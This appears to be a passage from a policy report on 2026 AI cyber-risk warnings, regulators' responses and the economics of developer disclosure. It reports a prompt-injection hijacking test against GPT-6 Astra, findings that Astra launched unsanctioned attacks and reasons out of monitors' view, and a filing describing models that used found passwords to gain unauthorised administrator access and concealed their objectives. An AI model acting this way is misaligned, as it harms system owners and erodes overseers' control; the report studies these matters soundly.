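The results so far provide little evidence about OpenAI's claim that Astra's safeguards made it safe enough to release, because AISI ran both its network test and its conduct test without them. The security firm Gray Swan tested a version with safeguards on and estimated that hidden instructions in web pages or files could hijack Astra in 8.5% of scenarios within 15 attempts, down from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is an improvement, but the test covered outsiders who trick the model while it works for someone else. It did not measure how long a determined user would need to talk Astra into an attack.

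| Statement | Outside evidence by early December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2025: models' hacking skills will keep rising fast | AISI's time horizons grew faster than their earlier trend | Held |
| Anthropic, April: Mythos Preview is a leap in writing exploits | About seven months ahead of trend on Epoch AI's index | Held |
| Anthropic, April: it is also a leap in finding flaws | Far more recorded flaws, but also far more spending; one minor flaw in curl | Too broad |
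| Anthropic, June: many rivals will catch up in 6 to 12 months | OpenAI did so within about three months | Too slow for OpenAI, untested for others |
| OpenAI, September: Astra is Critical, judged by zero-days | Irregular confirmed zero-days, but no success against fully hardened targets | Too broad on "many hardened" systems |
| OpenAI, September: Astra is Critical, judged by whole attacks | GPT-6 Astra took over Zero Energy in all 11 completed runs | Held for one network without defenders |
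| OpenAI, September: Astra stays within its scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI found more unsanctioned attacks in simulations | Too broad |
| OpenAI, September: Astra is harder to monitor | AISI found that it can do more reasoning unwritten | Held |
| OpenAI, September: safeguards reduce the risk enough for release | AISI tested with cyber safeguards off; Gray Swan tested only hijacking | Largely untested |

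## Whether regulators, customers and security teams can act on the warnings

The outside tests support most of what developers said about their models' hacking skills, but people can receive an accurate warning and change nothing. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) studied eighteen policies, such as nutrition labels and school report cards, that make organisations publish facts about their products or performance. The policies often failed because the information was incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to its intended users.

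According to Fung and colleagues, publishing information works when users factor it into decisions they already make and the organisation that published it then responds to their changed choices. A sugar label, for example, helps if shoppers check it when choosing between two cereals and the manufacturer that loses sales then changes its recipe.

Cyber-risk warnings are hard to compare because AI developers define their own risk levels, even where California requires them to publish something. *Targeting Transparency*, by Weil, Graham and Fung, discusses disclosure compelled by governments, which can prescribe one format so that shoppers can compare labels.

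The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider reject mandated disclosure altogether. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote that it "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, he and Schneider drew on studies of consumer protection, lending and medical consent, where disclosure had failed to inform people or improve their decisions. A reviewer in The Regulatory Review replied that they ignored many situations in which disclosure often seems to work.

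Much of their evidence concerns ordinary people facing fine print they have no time to read. Bank supervisors and security teams read warnings as part of their job and should make better use of them, but the owner of a dental practice is more like a borrower given a stack of loan documents.

### What regulators did after the Mythos announcement

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the model and were taking precautions, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026).

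Anthropic's private briefings are a more likely cause of the meeting with bank CEOs than its public warning, even though the meeting came so soon after the warning. The company had been consulting the cybersecurity agency CISA and had briefed senior officials before the launch, according to Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell thought the meeting was "undoubtedly a reflection of those discussions". It also helped that the bankers were already in town, as White House adviser Kevin Hassett said in remarks reported in Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

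The officials issued no rules, written record or public statement. Ovais Rehman Shah, the Cornell master's student who wrote the Notice & Comment article, argues that this could hurt the banks. If hackers later broke into a bank, shareholders could accuse its directors of ignoring a red flag, and investors could complain that its filings had left out a serious risk. The Federal Trade Commission could call the bank's security unreasonable given what the bank's chief executive had heard. In each case, nobody could easily prove what Bessent and Powell had said.

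The danger is speculative, since no court has ruled on whether such a briefing counts as a red flag. But Shah's remedy would take little effort. Officials would send each bank a confidential written summary, which the bank would have to pass to the board committee responsible for risk. Without a written summary, a spoken warning reaches the people who maintain a bank's servers only if the chief executive relays it accurately.

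The public announcement mattered more to officials whom Anthropic had not briefed. The Bank of Canada met the country's main lenders about Mythos on 10 April. The following week, finance ministers and central bankers came to Washington for the International Monetary Fund and World Bank spring meetings, expecting to discuss the Middle East, private credit and government debt. Mythos dominated their talks instead, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*.

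European regulators found little they could decide. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, did not think a framework existed for governing models like Anthropic's. The new head of the European Banking Authority said his agency was "contemplating what is the right answer". Most European regulators and banks could not test the model, and one bank executive said it was too early to know whether Anthropic's claims were true. Several large American banks were already using a test version, and JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said it revealed many vulnerabilities that needed fixing. Banks on both sides of the Atlantic had heard the same warning, but only those with access could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems.

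Britain had its own evidence because AISI had tested Mythos Preview. Ministers cited both AISI's findings and Anthropic's announcement in the UK government's *Open letter to business leaders*, according to the news site The Record. The letter recommended the Cyber Essentials certificate in basic security and a free service that tells organisations about possible attacks.

On 15 May the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published a joint statement on advanced AI models. Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) reports that the statement added no new requirements but signalled how the FCA expects firms to apply existing rules. Firms should be able to prevent, detect and contain faster AI-driven attacks, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026).

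This reaction comes closer than any other official one to the condition Fung and colleagues describe. British banks already have to show supervisors that they can withstand disruption, so the statement gave both sides something to raise at meetings they would have held anyway.

Anthropic's warning was only one cause of the statement. Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey had spoken about Mythos in April. But the officials wrote about current models in general, and by then AISI had also found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly as capable as Mythos.

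The officials also claimed more than AISI's evidence supported. In the text on the FCA website, they described current models' cyber capabilities as "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve". AISI had tested Mythos Preview only on weakly defended networks, and a bank that read only the joint statement would not have learned that. The officials' description may still be fair as a statement about speed and cost.

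The European Union waited much longer for evidence. Finance ministers and the European Central Bank demanded access to Mythos, and in June Anthropic offered it to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to The Next Web. In September, five months after the original announcement, ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's Astra (The Next Web, *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*). By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have. An insider told Techzine that AISI had not received it either.

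After consulting governments, companies and others, ENISA (2026) published recommendations in July without waiting for the tests. It referred to Aisle's work on small open models. According to CISO Community's *Cybersecurity in the frontier AI era*, ENISA advised organisations to move staff from finding flaws to ranking and fixing them, and said small businesses may need guidance and access to the latest models. It also wanted a plan to keep volunteers who maintain open-source software from being overwhelmed by reports. This advice is sensible and did not require access to the model, but ENISA needed access to learn which European systems were vulnerable.

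### The export controls of June 2026

The US government took its most forceful step against Anthropic's models two months after the Mythos announcement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Conner's October article on the government's licensing powers. Anthropic had released them three days earlier. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and the models returned the next day. Fable 5 was available for general use, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations for a time, Techzine reported.

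It is unclear what prompted the action. Anthropic's warnings are an obvious possible cause, since the company had spent two months telling officials and the public how dangerous such models could be. But the warnings do not easily explain the choice of models. Withdrawing Fable 5 took little hacking ability away from the public, because it already routed cybersecurity requests to an older model. The government also did not act against OpenAI's comparable model.

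The administration's existing dispute with Anthropic may have contributed. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic was fighting that label in court when it announced Mythos Preview. IBTimes UK's *Five Eyes Sounds Alarm Over AI Threat* noted that the measures barred foreign nationals, so concern about foreign access is another possible motive. These explanations are compatible, and nobody outside the government can say how much each one mattered.

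The restrictions also got in the way of defence. On 22 June, ten days after the restrictions began, the cyber agencies of the United States and four close allies told organisations to use AI to strengthen their security. At that point, the allies' companies could not use Anthropic's two strongest models. A warning can persuade officials that a model matters without helping them decide whether to give more defenders access to it or restrict it.

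### What security teams heard from developers and governments

The agencies that made this appeal belong to the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), they said they expected AI to transform attack and defence within months. They named no developer or model, and admitted that their practical advice was "not new" but said it was now urgent.

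Britain's NCSC was more specific on 1 December in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which responded to AISI's Zero Energy results. The table compares the advice of both with what developers had told defenders in April and August. The NCSC column is based on KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

| | Anthropic in April, open letter in August | Five Eyes, June | NCSC, December |
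|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | Install them sooner; fix the most dangerous weaknesses first | Speed them up, especially on operational systems with long update cycles | Patch internet-facing systems within hours |
| Internet exposure | No specific instruction | Ask whether each system needs to be exposed; isolate those that don't | Disconnect what does not need access; put many other systems behind identity checks or a private network |
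| Old systems | Upgrade or replace; add other protection where patching would interrupt a service | Treat unsupported systems as a strategic liability | Replace or remove any that staff cannot scan, patch or monitor; until then, assume intruders may be inside |
| Logins | Require more than a password | Strong authentication; regular reviews of who has access | Passkeys where possible, otherwise a second check |
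| Time left | A "limited window" | Months | Open models likely to have comparable skills during 2027 |

A competent security team would already have known most of what is in each column. The NCSC's version is the easiest to act on because the agency tells staff where to start and how fast to work. It also tells them to treat a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, which gives managers a reason to reconsider decisions to accept a known weakness.

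The NCSC thought the latest models could possibly, "perhaps likely", compromise some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of its basic standards. It did not regard AISI's result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. A company can check whether it meets the NCSC's standards, but it has no comparable way to find out whether its systems count as "hardened real-world critical systems" in OpenAI's definition of Critical.

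Patching within hours is a very demanding target when the median time to patch in Verizon's study was 43 days. Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026) explains why organisations cannot simply work faster. A patch may not exist yet, testing one takes time, and a temporary fix can force a business to decide which services it is willing to interrupt.

Even immediate patching would not stop every attack. In *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery*, CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity team, cites a Google estimate that attackers exploit newly disclosed flaws an average of seven days before the patch. CERT-EU concludes that exploitation typically comes first, but a few flaws exploited secretly for months could produce that average even if attackers exploited most flaws after the patch. The estimate still supports the NCSC's decision to start with internet exposure,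 because attackers on the internet cannot directly reach a system disconnected from it, whether or not a patch exists.

The attacks that organisations faced in autumn 2026 differed from the ones developers had warned about. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combined hacking software written for security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission.

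The attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and the NCSC thought the tools gave attackers no ability that a typical attacker would lack. The attacks differed from earlier ones in speed, cost and thoroughness. They were noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now. OpenAI's Critical threshold is about new exploits and novel methods, so a team that watched only for that label could have missed these attacks. Following the familiar advice would have protected a team against nearly everything the NCSC saw.

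### Whether practice changed

Between the Five Eyes statement and September, software makers issued patches at record rates, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). In November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that major suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The maintainers of Linux's core software had patched more than a thousand flaws in the previous month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

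The warnings were only part of the reason these companies and volunteers acted. They also had new models that find flaws with little effort, so they had the means to respond when the warnings came. A software maker with such a model has an obvious decision to make about whether to fix the flaws it finds.

The results create extra work for their customers. The Record reported that the NCSC had warned of a wave of updates as AI exposes decades of accumulated weaknesses, and had urged organisations to automate installation where they could. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, an account of a pilot that used advanced models to defend public bodies, reports that people still had to review the models' findings and that this limited the speed of repairs.

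It is much harder to tell whether the organisations that install the patches now do so faster. Verizon's figures are for 2025, before the warnings, so they provide a baseline. Its next annual study should show whether the median has fallen below 43 days, but a fall would not necessarily be due to the warnings. US federal agencies must also meet CISA's three-day deadline, so they may speed up because of that binding order rather than because of anything OpenAI or Anthropic said.

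The useful measures of whether customers are keeping up are the share of serious flaws still open after a fixed number of days and the time a typical repair takes. A rise in the total number of installed patches would not be enough to show this. If suppliers publish three times as many patches and customers install twice as many, customers have fallen further behind despite doing more work.

### What customers and insurers learn from a level

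The Critical label describes what Astra could do for an attacker without safeguards, but a company thinking of buying Astra would get the version with safeguards. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Action Plan* sets out the principle that more powerful or permissive cyber functions require stricter vetting and monitoring of the user. Most customers therefore cannot use the functions that contributed most to the label.

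Customers encounter the safeguards, including the interruptions to legitimate work that OpenAI warned about. Before signing a contract, a buyer would want to know how often these interruptions happen and how quickly someone can restore access. OpenAI's published refusal rate for jailbreaks does not help with this, because a model that refused every request, including legitimate ones, would score 100%.

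Such interruptions can hinder a security team in an emergency, as Hugging Face reportedly found when Anthropic's models would not help it respond to the break-in. A team that relies on a restricted model should find out in advance which tasks the model will refuse, and keep an alternative ready.

Customers can also lose all access to a model, as Fable 5's users did for nearly three weeks in June. No developer's risk level is designed to measure that danger, but governments are probably more likely to restrict a model with strong cyber abilities. A business that depends on such a model might reasonably consider how it would operate without it for a month.

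Administrators' own controls matter more to a buyer than whether the developer calls a model High or Critical. In AISI's simulations, clearly stated limits made Astra's unsanctioned attacks much rarer. An administrator can back up such limits by giving an agent only the accounts and network connections it needs, which is worthwhile at either rating.

In the August open letter, the signatories told businesses to "raise the security bar for what you buy", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Frontier AI cyber risk warnings grow louder as GPT-6 Astra is released*. A buyer could do this by requiring suppliers to report how quickly they fix serious flaws. A model's risk level adds only urgency to that negotiation. It applies equally to every supplier, so it does not help a hospital choose between two makers of patient-record software.

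Insurers have a similar difficulty. Several signed the open letter, but insurers base premiums partly on each client's defences, and Astra's label is the same for every client. The label could still affect how much cyber risk an insurer will hold in total, because many policyholders could claim at once if a model helped attackers exploit a flaw in widely used software. Bailey raised this problem for the financial system in a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bankers around the time of Astra's release, when he asked firms to prepare for simultaneous disruption at several companies or shared suppliers.

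There is little public evidence that insurers have changed their premiums or terms, or that buyers have rewritten their contracts, because of the risk level a developer assigns to a model. KBY Technologies expects company boards to start asking how long their staff take to install a supplier's patch on internet-facing systems. That figure would be more useful to an insurer than any model's risk level, because it differs between clients and a client can improve it.

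### What makes a rating usable

The colour code that the US government introduced in March 2002 for the threat of terrorism had the same weakness. It had five levels, from green to red. Officials never lowered the national level below yellow, the middle one, and people could rarely tell from a change of colour what to do differently. In April 2011 officials replaced the code with alerts that describe a particular threat as far as secrecy allows, recommend steps and have an expiry date.

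Software severity scores are closer to security teams' daily work. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System uses a published method to rate a flaw from 0 to 10. The score depends on whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether they need an account first, and how much damage they could do. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high" and scores from 9.0 are "critical", the same words OpenAI uses for its levels. To a security team, a critical flaw is a repair job with a deadline, whereas a model rated Critical gives the team nothing to repair.

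| Scale | What it rates | What the reader can do | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| US colour code | Threat of terrorism, usually across the country | Stay alert | When officials change the colour |
| US alerts since 2011 | A described threat | Follow the recommended steps | On a stated date |
| Software severity score | One flaw in specified software | Check for that software and install the fix | When the user has fixed the flaw |
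| OpenAI's Critical | One model's abilities before safeguards | Review defences in general | No set date |

Severity scores are also a poor guide to whether anyone will attack a flaw, because they measure how bad it is. A team that fixes flaws in order of severity can spend weeks on ones that no criminal uses. CISA's list of flaws already under attack helps to correct this. OpenAI and Anthropic could add similar detail to their warnings by saying which kinds of product their models broke most easily and when they expect rivals to catch up. Anthropic has already given its estimate of when rivals will do so. Both companies withhold much of the detail about products to protect users who have not installed a fix, but that reason is weaker once most users have installed it.

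OpenAI's label is more useful as a guide to action for OpenAI than for outsiders, because the company's framework attaches specific duties to it. A hospital that reads the label in a news report has no similar list of what to do.

### Whether repeated warnings dull attention

Security teams received many warnings in 2026. Australian regulators, Bailey, the signatories of the open letter and the FCA each issued one in the ten days or so before Astra's release. The NCSC then issued one in September, two in November and another on 1 December.

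Nobody seems to have measured whether people paid less attention to the warnings as the year went on, but the conditions for fatigue were present. Anthropic warned in April that the spread of such models could have severe consequences, yet in early November officials had still not seen exploitation rise in step with the number of flaws being discovered. A manager who had postponed other work in the spring could fairly have wondered whether the warning was a false alarm. The NCSC did not report a marked rise until three weeks later, and its report concerned cheap tools and old weaknesses.

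Officials show no sign of fatigue, but their behaviour is poor evidence of how others respond. A regulator can respond to a warning by publishing another one, which takes very little effort, whereas a security team has to take a system offline and may have to explain to colleagues why their work has stopped.

Researchers could look for fatigue by using patching records to compare how quickly the same organisations fixed similar flaws after each major warning. They would have to allow for the growing number of patches, because teams can fall behind through overload as well as inattention. If the NCSC's December post drew as strong a response as Anthropic's April announcement, repeating warnings would seem fairly harmless. However, the December post may be an unusually favourable case because it included a new test result and an instruction to patch within hours.

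## How incentives shape what developers disclose

Britain's NCSC had no model to sell when it published its December advice, so it had little reason to overstate or understate what AISI's tests had found. A developer deciding how much to publish about a model's hacking skills has to consider customers, investors, regulators and courts. Economists have studied such decisions since the early 1980s, and they predicted early on that companies would rarely withhold information.

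### Why silence should count against a company

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom reached this result in separate papers in 1981. They considered a seller who knows how good its product is and can either prove it or say nothing. Buyers who hear nothing suspect that the seller has something to hide, so the sellers with the best products disclose. This makes the remaining silent sellers look worse, which gives the next-best sellers a reason to disclose too.

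Suppose five AI developers have safety scores from 1 to 5, and each knows its own. Outsiders accept any score a developer proves and rate every silent developer at the average of the silent group. Each developer wants to maximize its rating minus what it pays to disclose. In the table, all five start silent, and developers leave the silent group as they find it worthwhile to disclose.

| Cost of disclosing | Still silent | Average | Who gains by disclosing |
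|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| None | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| None | 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| None | 1 | 1 | Nobody |
| 1.2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 5, which nets 3.8 |
| 1.2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 4, which nets 2.8 |
| 1.2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | Nobody, since 3 would net only 1.8 |

When developers lose nothing by disclosing, only the worst one stays silent, and outsiders can work out its score anyway. When disclosing makes a developer lose 1.2, developers 1, 2 and 3 all stay silent. Developer 1 benefits, because outsiders rate it at 2. Developer 3 gets a lower rating than it deserves but would do even worse by proving its score. For an AI developer, the loss could come from running the tests, showing rivals its methods and giving evidence to people who might sue.

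The result also depends on what outsiders expect. If they expected developer 3 to publish, they would rate the two silent developers at 1.5, so developer 3 would prefer to publish and net 1.8. Either publishing or silence can therefore persist as a custom once outsiders expect it.

Another difficulty, which Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985, is that outsiders may not know whether a company has anything to disclose. Suppose there are ten developers, two at each quality level from 1 to 5, and only one of each pair has tested its safety. Disclosure is free again. The five untested developers have nothing to publish, and their average quality is 3. The tested developers with scores of 1 and 2 can stay silent and pass as untested. The seven silent developers then average 18/7, or about 2.6, so tested developers with scores of 3 or more publish their results and the two worst do not.

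By Dye's argument, a developer has a reason not to run a test that might go badly. In February, OpenAI had no robust test of long-range autonomy, so it had no result that could settle whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed extra safeguards. Nobody has shown that OpenAI avoided such a test on purpose. But a rule that requires developers to run certain tests would make silence more informative, even if they did not have to publish every result.

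### Why a cyber level is harder to read than a quality score

Grossman and Milgrom assumed that sellers can prove what they say and that everyone agrees which products are better. Neither assumption fits cyber-risk warnings well. Strong hacking skill in a model is bad news to a regulator, but it may be a reason to buy for a company that wants the model to search its code for flaws. If a developer doesn't publish how skilled its model is at hacking, a customer may suspect that the model is weak, while an official may suspect that it is dangerous.

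Developers often can't prove a warning without revealing the exploit behind it, and a warning without proof is easy to make. Economists call such claims cheap talk. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still carry some information if the speaker and the listener want roughly similar things, but the information becomes less precise as their interests diverge.

In a simple version of their model, the danger of an AI system is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. Readers want their reaction to match the danger, and the developer always wants it to be 0.1 stronger. Readers could not trust an exact figure, because the developer would gain by adding a little to it. But they can trust the developer to choose between "low" for anything below 0.3 and "high" for anything above. They react to "low" at 0.15 and to "high" at 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. A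 developer whose system is exactly at 0.3 wants a reaction of 0.4, which is halfway between 0.15 and 0.65, so it has no preference between the two words. A developer with a safer system prefers "low", and one with a more dangerous system prefers "high".

If the developer wanted a reaction 0.25 stronger or more, readers could learn nothing from its wording. The same holds for a developer that wants readers to underreact. In either case, readers gain nothing by demanding more precise claims unless they can also check them. OpenAI's scale has two levels, as in the example, but for the simpler reason that each level brings its own safeguards.

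Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons extended this work in 1989 to a speaker with two audiences. They found that a speaker whom neither audience could believe in private can sometimes be believed in public, because the incentives to mislead the two audiences offset each other. The invented figures below show how this could work for a developer that must call its model either strong or weak. They give the developer's gain or loss from saying "strong" and being believed.

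| Effect of saying "strong" | Model really is strong | Model is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | +3 | +1, because customers soon notice |
| Regulation | −2 | −2 |
| Total | +1 | −1 |

If only customers were listening, the developer would call every model strong, and they would learn nothing. If only regulators were listening, it would call every model weak. When both are listening, the developer does best by telling the truth, but only while the two pressures are fairly evenly matched. If its loss from regulation were only 0.5, it would call every model strong, and if the loss were 4, it would call every model weak.

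Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), published the day after OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, described OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to persuade Wall Street that their businesses were sound while assuring governments that their models' risks were acceptable. If a company can tell investors one thing in a meeting and officials another in a briefing, the need to convince one audience doesn't limit what it tells the other. Public statements are therefore valuable even when officials already know what is in them, because both audiences can see them.

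### Which costs make a warning more believable

A developer can make a warning more believable by taking on a burden, but only if that burden would be harder to bear for a company whose warning was false. Delaying a release, restricting access and allowing outside testing all burden the developer, but they differ a good deal in how much harder they would be for a company issuing a false warning.

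Delaying a model's release is weak evidence that the model is highly capable, because a company loses fewer sales by holding back an ordinary model than an outstanding one. Delay is better evidence that the company fears what would happen after release, provided that the model was otherwise ready to sell, which outsiders can rarely tell.

A developer that restricts access to a model gives up paying customers, which few companies do without good reason. But scarcity can also make a product more attractive, and the restriction keeps out most of the people who could have checked the developer's claims about the risk. A restricted release is more convincing if the developer gives independent testers access and does not charge its selected users extra.

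Agreeing to outside testing is the best signal that a developer's warning is true, because a competent tester could embarrass a developer that has exaggerated but poses little risk to one that hasn't. OpenAI's designation of Astra became more believable when AISI's network test came out in December, although AISI could not confirm that Astra met every part of the definition.

Even so, the developer can weaken this signal by controlling what the tester publishes. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information about tests rarely shows the exact conditions, how far the conclusions apply elsewhere, or whether someone softened or withheld unfavourable findings. A developer could address part of this problem by agreeing before the test that the tester may publish whatever it finds, apart from details that would help attackers. A good result would then be more informative, because the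 developer would have risked the harm of a bad one being published.

### Pressures to speak

Some developers market themselves as cautious. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, notes that Anthropic courts business customers by stressing how seriously it takes safety. Such a company would be badly damaged if customers learned from someone else about a danger it had hidden, so it has more reason to be candid than a company without that reputation. It also has a reason to talk about danger in general terms, which is easier than publishing unflattering results.

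California lawmakers have created a duty to publish risk summaries and banned misleading statements, and the Federal Trade Commission has begun to compare some companies' public statements with their records. Securities law, by contrast, protects investors. When a company registers shares for sale to the American public, investors can sue it if the registration statement contains an important falsehood or omits an important fact. They generally do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

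Anthropic filed its Form S-1 Registration Statement (2026) on 26 October, more than six months after it announced Mythos Preview. According to Ortutay, 93 of the filing's 335 pages cover risk factors, the dangers that could reduce the value of the shares. SpaceX devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to them. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted about 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in the filing Meta made before going public.

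Anthropic warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people could use its models for "malware creation, phishing, and infrastructure attacks", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It added that attackers had already used AI to find software flaws and avoid detection. It also said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that this might reduce its ability to measure their alignment.

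The length of the list is weak evidence of how worried Anthropic is. A company can be sued for omitting a danger that later hurts its share price but is unlikely to be sued for listing one that never materialises, so its lawyers have good reason to list more. Under the cheap-talk model, investors should discount the general warnings and give more weight to specific facts that the company would have preferred not to report.

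The filing does contain some specific facts of that kind, including that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, Mills reports, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed system settings and reached someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. In September, however, it had judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

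Anthropic also admitted a conflict between its business and its safety work. It needs to build the best models to succeed, so their abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" suitable safeguards. This admission is more useful than the warning about humanity because it identifies a pressure that will affect decisions about particular releases.

Mills called the filing unusually candid, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was trying to sound as normal as possible and was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. His reading of the tone is plausible, because a company selling shares does not want investors to think it will sacrifice much of their money for safety. If he is right, Anthropic sounded more alarmed in April, when it was explaining why it would not sell a model, than in October,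 when it was selling shares.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else and called for a second kind of prospectus for the public. The gap exists because the law is meant to inform investors. A cyberattack on a hospital matters in a share prospectus because it could lead to lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation. An attack that harmed thousands of patients but could not be traced to Anthropic's model might hardly affect the shares.

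### Pressures to stay silent

A frightening label can drive away customers, though there is little direct evidence that a developer's own cyber rating has done so. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. A developer might reasonably fear the same response to a label it applies to its own model.

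Officials may also step in. Days after the government used export controls against Anthropic's models in June, Fortune ran an article by Roytburg (2026), *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, whose headline added that the government could shut the company down. Whether or not Anthropic's warnings contributed to the action, other developers could conclude that drawing officials' attention to a model is bad for business. A developer that promises to stop work at a certain level faces further pressure, which Karnofsky described when explaining why Anthropic had abandoned its strict pause rule.

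Litigation became a more immediate concern on 12 November, when four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The plaintiffs are Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). The groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026).

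The plaintiffs rely heavily on the companies' own words. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. They quote Altman, Elon Musk and a Google DeepMind paper on the destruction of humanity, and Mark Zuckerberg on the misuse of AI in cybersecurity. They also cite incidents in which AI agents broke into, or tried to break into, outside systems, starting with the Hugging Face break-in. After setting out the warnings, they write that "Defendants are not wrong".

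If the companies tell the court that their leaders were speculating, they weaken the warnings they have given to governments and the public, but standing by those warnings helps the plaintiffs show that the danger is real. Without disowning the warnings, they can still argue that their safeguards are adequate, or that a court should not decide whether an industry may continue.

A statement written for one audience can quickly be used by another. In its share filing, Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. It did so to protect itself from shareholder lawsuits. Two days after Anthropic filed an amended version of the document, plaintiffs cited the passage in support of a lawsuit on behalf of the public.

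Company lawyers could respond by asking staff to say less. They could also prefer broad warnings about AI to findings about a named model, because a broad warning is less of an admission. It is too early to know whether they have done either. Silence would protect a company only partly, since it can also face claims that it knew of a danger and failed to warn people. Silence also could not undo past statements. The plaintiffs quote Altman and Musk on catastrophe, including some statements from 2014 and 2015, when neither was selling an advanced AI model.

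### When security is a good reason to withhold

A developer that withholds an exploit may be protecting users, its reputation or both. The clearest recent case for secrecy concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings, and would not publish their methods or exactly when they found them.

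The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. They urged organisations to switch to those standards quickly and brought their own deadline forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

Secrecy does relatively little harm to defenders here, because an organisation can move to the new cryptographic standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. A hospital that wants to fix a software flaw, by contrast, has to know which program contains it. Attackers would gain a lot from the method, because replacing cryptography across the internet takes years. The companies' promise to move their own systems early also makes their warning more believable, since such a project is expensive and would be partly wasted if the danger were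 invented.

Anthropic had made the opposite choice in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a deliberately weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publication helped other researchers without endangering anyone. The two cases suggest that it is sensible to publish the details of an attack when nobody yet depends on the broken system and to withhold them while many people do.

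The reason for withholding the dates is less obvious. A hostile state might learn from an exact date which generation of models is strong enough to find the weaknesses. But outsiders would need the dates to check the companies' claim that they reported the weaknesses "promptly". Anthropic could have adapted the digital fingerprints it published for Mythos Preview's flaws to address both concerns, but the companies announced nothing similar.

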